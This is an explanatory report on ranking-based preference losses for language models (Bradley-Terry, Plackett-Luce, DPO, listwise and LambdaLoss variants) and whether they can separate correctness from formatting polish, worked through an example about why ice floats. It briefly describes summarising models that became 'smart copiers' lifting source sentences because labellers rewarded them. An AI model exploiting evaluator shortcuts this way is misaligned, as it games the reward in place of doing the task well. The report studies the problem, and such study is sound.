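# Can ranking-based preference losses separate content quality from presentational polish?

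## What are ranking-based preference losses, and what counts as polish?

Ranking-based preference losses are training objectives for language models. Each takes several responses to the same prompt, ranked from best to worst, and computes a number that falls as the model's scores come closer to that ranking. Developers apply them late in training, when the model can already write fluent text, to steer it towards answers people prefer. The data records only the ranking, so it doesn't show whether an answer won because it was right or because it had tidy headings, and the trained model will produce more of whatever won.

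### From preferences to a trained model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) set a pattern that later work has mostly kept. A language model writes four continuations of a prompt, and a hired labeller picks the best. The researchers then train a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a single number, to score preferred responses higher. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses that score well.

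*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, adds a stage of imitation before the ranking stage. About 40 contractors wrote demonstration answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labellers also ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained the reward model on these rankings. Language models can also do the ranking in place of human labellers, and often do.

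Labellers rank answers instead of scoring each one because Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for absolute scores and found that people could not make fine distinctions consistently. Ranking a list takes less reading per comparison than judging separate pairs, since a labeller who has read a long prompt once can judge several answers to it. An ordering of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and an ordering of nine contains 36.

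The judgements are noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In the 2019 work the researchers themselves agreed on about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%. A loss for such data therefore needs a model of preference as a matter of probability, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference of their scores. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r$:

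$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. To train the reward model, developers minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the winner of a pair and $y_l$ the loser. The loss is large when the loser scores much higher and close to zero when the winner does.

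The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every response's score for a given prompt doesn't change it. Because a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own, the InstructGPT team had to set a zero point, which they did by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

The simplest way to use rankings is to break each list into all its pairs and apply the same loss to every pair. The InstructGPT team did this, and *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) traces the practice into later work. Pairs from one list overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs together as one training example. A listwise loss instead treats the list as a whole. The best-of-four loss of 2019 was already listwise, and the Plackett-Luce model extends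 it to full rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response, then of the best of the rest, and so on.

### Training without a separate reward model

In the reinforcement learning stage, developers train the language model to earn a high reward, $r$, but penalise it for drifting from the version they started with. The model in training is called the policy, $\pi_\theta$, the starting version is called the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a constant, $\beta$, sets how heavily drift is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) noted in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this trade-off has an exact solution. The ideal policy's probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

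Solving that relation for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy. It equals $\beta$ times the log ratio of policy to reference probability, plus a term that comes from the rescaling. The extra term is a sum over every possible response, which would be hopeless to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. In a Bradley-Terry comparison of two responses to one prompt it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward of direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model:

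$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference has an implicit reward of about 0.23. The pairwise loss uses this implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Each update makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and the updates are largest for pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues derive the same result for Plackett-Luce rankings.

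DPO removes the separate reward model but doesn't make polish easier to separate from content. If formatted answers win comparisons, DPO directly raises the probability of formatted answers, while methods with a reward model first convert the preference into a score. Both approaches combine everything that influenced the labeller into one number per response.

Besides ranking outputs, the InstructGPT labellers rated each one's overall quality from 1 to 7 and marked yes-or-no boxes for faults such as hallucination (stating invented facts) and failure to follow the instruction. The form had no box for presentation, and the reward model's loss used only the comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier seen labellers reward a shortcut. Their summarising models became what they called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source text, and labellers preferred the results even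 to summaries written by people. The researchers suggested, as one explanation, that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

### Where content ends and polish begins

Content quality is how correct, complete and useful a response is, whatever its appearance. Polish is surface presentation: headings, lists, bold text, layout, emojis, and length that adds no information. A practical way to distinguish them is to make a restyled copy of a response, with the same content but different formatting or length, and count any difference between the two versions as polish.

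Research on reading makes a similar distinction. *Construction of Cognitive Maps to Improve Reading Performance by Text Signaling* describes bold type, headings and the like as signals that emphasize a text's structure or particular points without adding anything new. But researchers study these signals because they can help people understand and remember a text, so some cases are hard to classify as either content or polish.

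Presenting figures in a table instead of prose can improve comprehension, but it does not always do so. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 UK residents the benefits and harms of either antibiotics for ear infections or the flu vaccine. Half the conditions used a small table and half used prose with the same information. With the summary in front of them, people who saw the table scored 0.39 of a standard deviation higher on twelve comprehension questions. Six weeks later, their advantage in recall was slight (0.12). *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, a systematic review, found three comparisons of tables with text. In two, on prostate and breast cancer, the formats performed similarly, with 60 to 64% of readers answering correctly in every group. In the third, again on ear infections,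 85% answered correctly with the table and 72% with text.

A numbered list for a procedure is similar. *Ten simple rules for typographically appealing scientific texts* recommends numbering especially for step-by-step instructions. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, another systematic review, reports five studies in which patients misread labels more often when an instruction had several parts. One proposed fix is to give each part its own line, which changes only the layout but might keep a patient from skipping a step.

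Bold text scattered at random is easy to classify as polish because it adds no information. It also draws the eye to the wrong words, and inappropriate highlighting already present in a passage can lower students' comprehension of it. A labeller skimming nine answers may still rank an answer higher for it.

The words "whatever its appearance" determine how to classify all of these. The table and the prose have the same content quality, and the gain in comprehension is a benefit of polish. Some polish helps the reader, so polish is not the same as bias. Length needs the qualification in the definition because a longer answer may be padded or more complete, and a word count cannot distinguish the two.

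How useful formatting is depends on the request. Anthropic's standing instructions for its chat model, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), call for the "minimum formatting needed for clarity" and for none in personal or emotional conversations, where it would sound too formal. OpenAI's formatting guidance also aims for clarity and usability. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare two anonymous models. For each standard deviation by which a response used more code blocks than its rival, its odds of winning were 13% higher on coding requests and 6% lower on writing requests. The study sorted requests by keyword, so the split is rough, but a fixed bonus for code blocks seems unlikely to suit both.

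The benefit of formatting ordinary prose may be close to zero. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a small test with 30 pairs of answers. Each pair presented the same content in markdown (the plain-text code for headings, bullets and bold) and as prose. Two annotators chose markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts, which could easily happen by chance, and they agreed with each other barely more often than chance would predict. Four of the five language models that judged the same pairs chose markdown far more often than the annotators did.

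### Two meanings of "separate"

Because polish can be worth something, "separating" it from content can mean either of two things.

One way to separate content quality from polish is to score them separately. Training would produce a content score and a polish score, and a developer could then decide how much polish should count for each kind of task. It might count a good deal in a comparison of drug risks and not at all in a message of condolence. The other way is to ignore polish. Training would still produce a single score, but it would stay the same however a response was restyled.

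Ignoring polish is the simpler aim, and it suits questions where being right is what matters. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Headings and bullets don't affect this ranking. Hedging does, but it changes what an answer asserts, so it counts as content. The drawback of ignoring polish is that useful formatting, such as a helpful table, is rewarded no more than random bolding.

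Scoring content and polish separately avoids that loss but requires much more of the data. Zilinskas and colleagues found in their votes that the models users preferred also formatted more. Formatting may have swayed the voters, or better models may organise their answers better as part of answering well. Correcting for style would remove a bias in the first case and a real sign of quality in the second. They concluded that only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed could decide between the two explanations.

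### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose someone asks a language model why ice floats on water. A correct answer explains that water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid. A wrong answer claims that ice floats because it is colder. Each answer is written twice with the same claims, once as a plain paragraph and once with a heading, bullets and bold key terms. Suppose also that a reward model adds a fixed amount for correctness and a fixed amount for formatting.

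| Answer | Score if correctness adds 2 and formatting adds 1 | Score if correctness adds 1 and formatting adds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and formatted | 3 | 3 |
| Correct and plain | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong and formatted | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong and plain | 0 | 0 |

Both reward models rank the correct, formatted answer first and the wrong, plain one last, but they order the middle two differently. Under Bradley-Terry, the correct but plain answer beats the wrong but formatted one 73% of the time with the first model's scores and 27% of the time with the second's.

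A test that checks only which response scores highest can miss this. Most prompts in RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, come with four responses, only one of which is correct. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) uses these lists to check whether the scores of Bradley-Terry reward models give trustworthy probabilities. If the correct response in such a list is also the best formatted, both reward models in the table would pass.

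After training on rankings, we can check whether the score orders the four answers by content, with the plain correct answer above the formatted wrong one, and whether we can tell how much correctness and formatting each contributed. Either can be true without the other. In the right-hand column, subtraction recovers both contributions exactly (formatting adds 2 whether the answer is correct or wrong), but the answers are still not ordered by content. A reward model may also order every list it is given by content while nobody can tell what formatting added, because the correct answers in those lists were always the formatted ones. Subtraction works here only because the example contains restyled copies. Responses sampled in the ordinary way usually differ in both content and polish, and formatting may also help a correct answer more than a wrong one, so that no single number describes its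 contribution.

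## How does the Plackett-Luce loss turn a ranking into reward scores?

The four answers about ice can be ranked in 24 different orders. The Plackett-Luce model uses the answers' scores to calculate a probability for each order. Training adjusts the scores to make the orders that labellers gave more probable.

### A ranking as a series of choices

The model treats a ranking as repeated picks of the best response left. The chance of picking a given response at any stage is $e$ raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the responses still available (a formula known as the softmax). The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these chances. With the responses numbered from best to worst:

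$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

The product stops at $K-1$ because only one response remains for the last pick. With two responses, the product has a single factor, the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that researchers who train search engines to rank documents call this loss ListMLE.

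The reward model that adds 2 for correctness and 1 for formatting scores the four answers 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the labeller ranks them in that order, the stages work out as follows.

| Stage | The labeller picks | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct and formatted | $e^3/(e^3+e^2+e^1+e^0)$ | 0.644 |
| 2 | Correct and plain | $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0)$ | 0.665 |
| 3 | Wrong and formatted | $e^1/(e^1+e^0)$ | 0.731 |

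The product is about 0.313, so the loss is 1.16. Even when the scores describe the labeller perfectly, the labeller would produce this order less than a third of the time, though it is still the most likely of the 24 possible orders. Swapping the middle two answers, so that the wrong but formatted one ranks above the correct but plain one, lowers the probability to 0.139. The complete reverse order has a probability of 0.0008.

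### The same model as a noisy sort

Suppose the labeller forms an impression of each response, equal to its score plus a random error, and sorts the responses by impression. If the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the resulting order also follows the Plackett-Luce model exactly. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (Ma, Yi and colleagues, 2021) credits this result to a 1977 paper by Yellott. The standard deviation of the error is about 1.28, more than the one-point gap between neighbours in the example, so it isn't surprising that the order varies so much.

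The blog post *Survey Statistics* outlines why the two descriptions agree. The exponential of each impression with its sign flipped behaves like a random waiting time, with a rate of $e^r$ for a response with score $r$. Ranking the responses from best to worst then means ordering them from the shortest waiting time to the longest. The probability that a response comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax of the first stage. The time already elapsed has no effect on how much longer the other responses will take, so the same calculation applies to them once the first is removed, and that gives the softmax over the remaining responses.

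The noisy sort is convenient for simulation. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) describes how to draw random rankings by adding Gumbel noise to the scores and sorting. The noisy sort also shows that the rest of the list doesn't affect whether the labeller puts one response above another, since that depends only on the labeller's impressions of those two. The correct but plain answer beats the wrong but formatted one 73% of the time in a list of four, just as it does in a list of two. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and real labellers may violate it.

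### What the gradient pushes up and down

Training moves the scores in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For the response in position $i$, the push on its score is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = w_i - \sum_{k=1}^{\min(i,\,K-1)} p_k(i)$$

Here $p_k(i)$ is the model's probability of picking response $i$ at stage $k$, and $w_i$ is 0 for the last-ranked response and 1 for the others. The push on a response is therefore 1 if it won a stage, minus the sum of its predicted chances of winning each stage it took part in. The table gives the pushes for the four answers, ranked as before, at the start of training, when we can suppose all the scores are equal, and once the scores have reached 3, 2, 1 and 0.

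| Answer, in ranked order | Push when all scores are equal | Push when scores are 3, 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and formatted | +0.75 | +0.36 |
| Correct and plain | +0.42 | +0.10 |
| Wrong and formatted | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Wrong and plain | −1.08 | −0.39 |

Apart from rounding, each column adds up to zero, so one response's score can rise only if others fall. The third response's score falls slightly even though it beat the fourth, because it lost the first two stages. The pushes are smaller in the second column because the scores already make this ranking fairly likely.

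A reward model can't change one response's score in isolation, because it scores responses by features that other responses share. If the score is a weighted sum of correctness and formatting, as in the example, the push on each weight is the sum of the pushes on the responses that have that feature. Starting from equal scores, this ranking pushes the weight on correctness up by 1.17 and the weight on formatting up by 0.67. The increase for formatting is reasonable here, since the labeller ranked the formatted version higher both times the content was the same.

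If the list contains only the correct, formatted answer and the wrong, plain one, the winner's push is 0.5, which raises the weights on correctness and formatting by 0.5 each. The update is the same whether the labeller checked the physics or just liked the bullets, because each response has a single score and the loss has no term for why the labeller preferred it.

### The listwise version of DPO

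Rafailov and colleagues derive a DPO loss for rankings by the same substitution they use for pairs. The reward is the implicit reward $\hat r(x,y)$ plus the rescaling term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the normalising constant. Put that into the Plackett-Luce formula, and the numerator at every stage is multiplied by $Z(x)^\beta$. So is every term of the denominator. The factor cancels at each stage separately, which leaves

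$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}}$$

With two responses, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The loss pushes each response's log-probability by the amount in the previous table, multiplied by $\beta$.

### Only differences within a list count

Any term that is the same for every response to the prompt cancels, including $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for whole rankings as well as pairs. For example, scores of 103, 102, 101 and 100 would give the same ranking probability as before, 0.313.

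Listwise training doesn't provide an absolute reward scale, since the proof covers lists of any length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly lists such a scale among its advantages over pairwise training. DPO's implicit reward does have a definite level for each prompt, but that level comes from the rule that the policy's probabilities must sum to one, not from the labellers' rankings.

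Suppose all four answers had been polished with headings and bullets. If this formatting adds the same amount to each score, that amount cancels, so the ranking contains no information about its size, and collecting more such rankings wouldn't help.

The manual for Stata's *cmrologit* command, which fits the Plackett-Luce model, gives an example in which personnel managers rank job applicants. The size of a manager's firm is the same for every applicant in a ranking, so its direct effect can't be identified, and the command drops the variable. A neural reward model has no list of variables to check. If the responses within each list all have the same formatting, the model's bonus for headings will depend on its starting weights and the rest of its training, and the loss won't reveal the problem.

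A feature that all the responses share can still affect their order if its effect depends on something that differs between them. For example, if headings help a thorough answer more than a sketchy one, they add more to the thorough answer's score, and only the amount common to both scores cancels.

### Order, but not the size of the gap

The loss uses only the order of the responses, so a labeller who found the first answer far better than the second supplies the same data as one who barely preferred it. The gap between two responses' scores widens the more often one is ranked above the other, so it measures how consistently the rankings agree. A small improvement in layout that every labeller notices could therefore produce a larger gap than a serious error that half of them miss.

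The gaps are also relative to the noise in the labellers' choices. Stata's manual, citing Allison (1999), warns that this makes it risky to compare weights between groups. If labellers judge code less consistently than essays, the weights on correctness and formatting will both be smaller for code, even if labellers care about each as much as they do in essays. The ratio of the two weights within one kind of task is safer to interpret.

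To learn how strong a preference is, developers need to collect more than the order. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes asking annotators whether a response is slightly or significantly better. Developers can then turn the answer into a margin by which the scores should differ, or into a soft label, a target probability between 0 and 1. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the time an annotator took to choose as a signal of strength. It applies the Plackett-Luce loss to comparisons ranked by strength, and adds an artificial item with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom so that the predicted strengths tend to be positive. This supplies a scale, but each preference still gets a single number, which doesn't distinguish a quick choice made because one answer was obviously right from one made because it was obviously tidier.

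### The exploded logit and the Cox model

Other fields have used the same formula for decades. Economists call it the rank-ordered logit, and marketing researchers call it the exploded logit because it splits a ranking into separate choices. A ranking of three items becomes two observations, a choice from all three and a choice from the two that remain.

These fields often use the model to divide a preference into the contributions of separate attributes, which is the subject of this report. In Stata's example, 22 managers ranked fictitious applicants described by ten attributes. Fitting the model to eight of the rankings, all for research jobs, gave a weight of 3.14 for good grades, 2.91 for a year of work experience and 0.76 for an education that suited the job. Age and sex had no clear effect. Eight rankings is very little data, but each attribute's weight can be estimated because the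 applicants were described by known attributes that varied within the rankings. A reward model uses the same formula, but a neural network computes the score from raw text, so there is no separate coefficient for formatting.

In medical statistics, the formula appears in the Cox proportional hazards model, which relates patients' characteristics to how long they survive. A patient's hazard is the rate of dying at a given moment among those still alive. The model multiplies a baseline hazard, which is shared by all patients and may change over time, by $e$ to the power of the patient's score. When one patient dies, the probability that it was a particular patient is $e$ to the power of that patient's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over everyone who was still alive just before the death. The baseline cancels, just as $Z(x)$ does in DPO. The product of these probabilities over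 all deaths is Cox's partial likelihood, which has the same form as the Plackett-Luce probability.

The race described earlier is a simple case of this, with the best response finishing first. Stata's command fits rankings with its Cox routine, following a 1994 paper by Allison and Christakis. The command treats a higher rank as a shorter waiting time, and handles unranked items the same way it would handle patients who were still alive when a study ended.

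Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, extends the connection to reward models and DPO, and describes it as relatively little known. He points out that these methods also make Cox's assumption that the ratio between any two hazards stays constant. He expects them to misjudge preferences on subjects that polarise the population.

The weights also depend on whether we model the labeller as picking the best response first or the worst. Switching from one to the other doesn't simply reverse their signs, because the Gumbel distribution isn't symmetrical. In Stata's analysis of the ranked applicants, the weight for good grades was 1.98 working from the top and −1.21 working from the bottom. With so few rankings, some of the difference may be peculiar to that dataset. Still, working from the top is an assumption about how labellers behave, and a ranking doesn't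 show how the labeller produced it.

### Whole rankings or all the pairs

The InstructGPT team split each ranking into pairs instead of fitting the whole ranking at once. Both methods estimate the same underlying scores, because under Plackett-Luce the order of any two responses follows Bradley-Terry regardless of the other responses in the list. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that if the rankings follow Plackett-Luce and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, both methods converge on the true weights, as far as the comparisons in the data can determine them.

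They also show that fitting the whole ranking is more precise when there is plenty of data. The pairs from one list overlap, but the pairwise loss treats them as independent. If they were independent, the six comparisons among four answers could come out in 64 ways. Only 24 of these are rankings, and the rest contain cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In simulations with up to 500 lists, the whole-ranking method had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater for lists of nine than for lists of four.

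Other theoretical work also finds that rankings are efficient data. According to *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018), learning which item is best can take about $m$ times fewer queries if each one returns the top $m$ items in order instead of only the winner. Under Plackett-Luce, comparisons within one ranking are independent if the pairs share no items, so a list of eight would provide four independent judgements. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) suggests that the resulting gain may be an artefact of the model, since a person ranking several copies of the same two items would be unlikely to judge each pair afresh. Similarly, a labeller who favours bold text will probably do so throughout the list.

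In practice, the choice between Plackett-Luce and pairwise training seems to make little difference. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna rank images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task, then trained reward models with Plackett-Luce or with all the pairs from rankings of the same size. They tested three tasks with lists of three, four and five images. The largest gap was on a button-pressing task with lists of five, where the robot succeeded 26% of the time with Plackett-Luce and 7% with pairs. No difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but with only five runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. The paper also cites work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which a method based on splitting rankings into pairs needed less computation and performed better.

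Training on pairs need not take more computing time than training on whole rankings. Most of the computation goes into running each response through the reward model, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that keeping a prompt's pairs together requires only one pass per response, so a list of nine needs nine passes instead of 36. Whole-ranking training also needs nine. Developers who use pairs do have to balance the prompts, because a list of nine yields six times as many pairs as a list of four. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that averaging over each prompt's pairs stops the longer lists from dominating. The Plackett-Luce loss has a milder version of the same imbalance, because a list of nine has eight stages and a list of four has three.

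The choice makes little difference for separating content from polish, because both methods estimate the same differences between scores. Using whole rankings may reduce the number of lists needed, but it doesn't add information about why a response won.

### Incomplete rankings and ties

Labellers often rank only part of a list. If they order only the top few responses, the Plackett-Luce product stops after those. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow complex instructions, keeps only the first stage because its data identifies one good response and several unordered worse ones. Stopping early discards information. In Stata's example, the standard error for the weight on good grades was 1.11 using only the managers' first choices, compared with 0.45 using their full rankings.

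Gaps elsewhere in the ranking are harder to handle. If a labeller names the best and worst of four cars but doesn't order the middle two, Stata's command can't use the full answer. Splitting the ranking into pairs works with any pattern of gaps, because a developer can leave out the pairs that nobody compared. However, Ma and colleagues note that this uses the data less efficiently.

Labellers may also have to rank two responses they can hardly tell apart. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) allow for unreliable rankings by mixing in a share of the loss for the least likely ranking, which always runs from the lowest score to the highest. In the four-answer example, that ranking has a loss of 7.16, so a 10% share raises the total from 1.16 to 1.76. The extra term grows as the scores spread out, which discourages large gaps. In their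 experiments, the extra term did little harm when the rankings were clean and helped when they were noisy.

When a labeller declares a tie, the standard approach is to assume that a strict preference exists but is unknown, and to add up the probabilities of every order consistent with the answer. A tie between the middle two answers in the example has a probability of 0.313 + 0.139, or about 0.45. The number of orders grows very quickly with the size of the tied group and exceeds $10^{18}$ for a group of 20. Ma and colleagues replace the sum with a numerical integral whose computing time grows roughly with the cube of the group's size. The plain sum is manageable for the short lists that labellers usually rank.

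Under this approach, if a labeller ranks a plain answer and a formatted copy of it as equal, the tie doesn't change the answers' scores, even though it is very direct evidence that the formatting didn't matter to that labeller. The probabilities of the two possible orders sum to 1 whatever the scores are, so the loss is always zero. A pairwise loss with a soft label of one half would use the tie, because it is lowest when the two scores are equal.

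## What changes when a loss gives some ranks more weight?

The Plackett-Luce loss has no setting that makes a mistake at the top of a list count more than one at the bottom. Because people read search results from the top down, search engine researchers developed rank-weighted losses, in which errors at some positions count more. Language model developers have since adopted them. These losses contain no term for content or polish, but they still affect how strongly training pushes on each, because the two attributes distinguish responses at different places in the list.

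### Weighting the stages

The simplest method is to multiply each stage of the Plackett-Luce loss by a weight. Lan, Zhu and colleagues, in *Position-Aware ListMLE*, use weights $\alpha_k$ that shrink down the list:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \alpha_k \log \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

If every weight is 1, the weighted loss is the ordinary loss. *Listwise Generative Retrieval Models via a Sequential Learning Process* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses weights of $2^{K-k}-1$, so the three stages of a four-response ranking have weights of 7, 3 and 1.

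Lan and colleagues argue that the ordinary loss doesn't favour the top ranks, even though it starts with the best response, because a ranking has the same probability whichever order we multiply its parts in. They compare two models that rank the same five documents. The first swaps the top two and gets the rest right, while the second gets the top two right and reverses the last three. The ordinary loss is lower for the first model (3.2 against 4.7), though someone using a search engine would probably prefer the second.

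Heavier weights at the top can reverse this result, but only if they are very heavy. Tang and colleagues' formula gives weights of 15, 7, 3 and 1 for five documents, and the first model still has the lower loss (27.8 against 29.2). With the other weights unchanged, the top weight would have to exceed about 21 for the second model to have the lower loss.

Suppose again that the labeller ranks the four answers about ice by content first and that all the scores start equal. The stages then affect the weights for correctness and formatting as follows.

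| Stage | The labeller picks | Push on correctness | Push on formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct and formatted | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2 | Correct and plain | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| 3 | Wrong and formatted | 0 | +0.50 |

The first stage pushes correctness and formatting equally, because the winner has both. A plain correct answer beats a formatted wrong one only at the second stage. With stage weights of 7, 3 and 1, the total push on correctness is 1.83 times the push on formatting, up from 1.75 with the ordinary loss. This small gain comes from the low weight on the third stage, which concerns formatting alone. If we kept raising the weight on the first stage, the ratio would fall towards 1, so emphasising the top of the list doesn't help separate content from polish when the best answer has both.

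### ListNet's softmax loss

ListNet uses a numerical label for how good each response is, instead of only the order of the responses. *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains that ListNet treats these labels as Plackett-Luce scores and compares the probabilities they imply with the model's. Comparing every possible ranking would take too long, so in practice ListNet compares only each response's chance of coming first.

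Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, adapted several losses from search to language models, using DPO's implicit reward as the score $s$. Their version of ListNet's loss divides each label $\psi_k$ by the sum of the labels:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\psi_k}{\sum_j \psi_j} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If the four answers have labels of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, their target shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. Training pushes each score by the target share minus the model's current probability of picking that answer first. If the scores start equal, this raises the weight on correctness by 0.33 and the weight on formatting by 0.17.

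*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) uses a similar loss but adds weights for attributes such as helpfulness and fluency. Unlike weights on ranks, these can directly change the balance between attributes, but they require a separate reward for each attribute, which an ordinary ranking doesn't provide.

### How LambdaLoss weights a pair

Search researchers often measure the quality of a ranking by its discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. Each item contributes a gain, $2^{\psi}-1$, divided by a discount that grows with its rank, $\log_2(1+\text{rank})$. The normalised version, NDCG, divides the total by the highest total possible. Neither can serve directly as a training loss, because both stay constant as the items' scores change until two items swap places, and then they jump.

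An algorithm called LambdaRank works around this by weighting each pair in the ordinary pairwise loss by how much the measure would change if the two items swapped places. It worked well before anyone knew what loss it was minimising. Wang and colleagues supplied one, as a special case of a family they called LambdaLoss. The form that Liu and colleagues use, in a method they call LiPO-λ, is

$$L = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

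$$\Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

The first factor is the difference in gain, and the second is the difference in rank discount, where $\tau_i$ is the rank that the model's current scores give response $i$. So the weights change during training whenever the model's ranking changes.

The next table gives the weights for the four answers when the model's order matches the labeller's. The labels are again 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 from top to bottom. A labeller who ranks by polish first puts the wrong but formatted answer second and the correct but plain answer third.

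| Pair | What differs | Weight if the labeller ranks by content first | Weight if the labeller ranks by polish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, formatted and correct, plain | Formatting | 0.152 | 0.370 |
| Correct, formatted and wrong, formatted | Correctness | 0.370 | 0.152 |
| Correct, formatted and wrong, plain | Both, on the same side | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| Correct, plain and wrong, formatted | Both, on opposite sides | 0.043 | 0.043 |
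| Correct, plain and wrong, plain | Correctness | 0.118 | 0.018 |
| Wrong, formatted and wrong, plain | Formatting | 0.018 | 0.118 |

When the labeller ranks by content first, the two pairs that differ only in correctness have a combined weight of 0.49, and the two that differ only in formatting have 0.17. In this ranking, correctness moves an answer up two places and formatting moves it up one. When the labeller ranks by polish first, the totals are swapped. Among these four pairs, the combined weight is larger for the attribute that produces larger gaps in rank, so the loss emphasises headings if they sway the labeller.

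Only one pair shows whether content or polish matters more to the labeller, and its weight is just 0.043 because the two answers are neighbours in the middle of the list. If the labeller puts content first and a model swaps these two answers, the model still achieves 97% of the best possible DCG.

As a result, LambdaLoss can favour content less than an unweighted pairwise loss does. Suppose the labeller ranks by content first, and the model's scores are nearly equal but already in the right order. The push on correctness is then twice the push on formatting if all six pairs have equal weight, but only about 1.6 times with LambdaLoss weights.

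### Correcting a reward model that favours polish

The difference is clearer when the reward model already favours polish. This example uses the model that adds 1 for correctness and 2 for formatting, with a ranking from a labeller who puts content first. Each loss has its own scale, so the ratios and signs in the table matter more than the sizes.

| Loss | Push on correctness | Push on formatting |
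|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | +1.32 | −0.45 |
| Plackett-Luce | +1.02 | −0.43 |
| Position-aware ListMLE, weights 7, 3, 1 | +4.15 | −1.04 |
| ListNet, as in LiPO | +0.10 | −0.21 |
| LambdaLoss, as in LiPO | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| LambdaLoss, weights based on distance | +0.22 | −0.07 |

The usual LambdaLoss weights are the only ones here that initially increase the formatting bonus, which caused the error. The misordered pair pushes the bonus down, but that pair's weight is still 0.043, and the pairs in which the formatted answer is better push it up slightly more. The model should still reach the right order, because the weight on correctness rises about five times as fast as the bonus.

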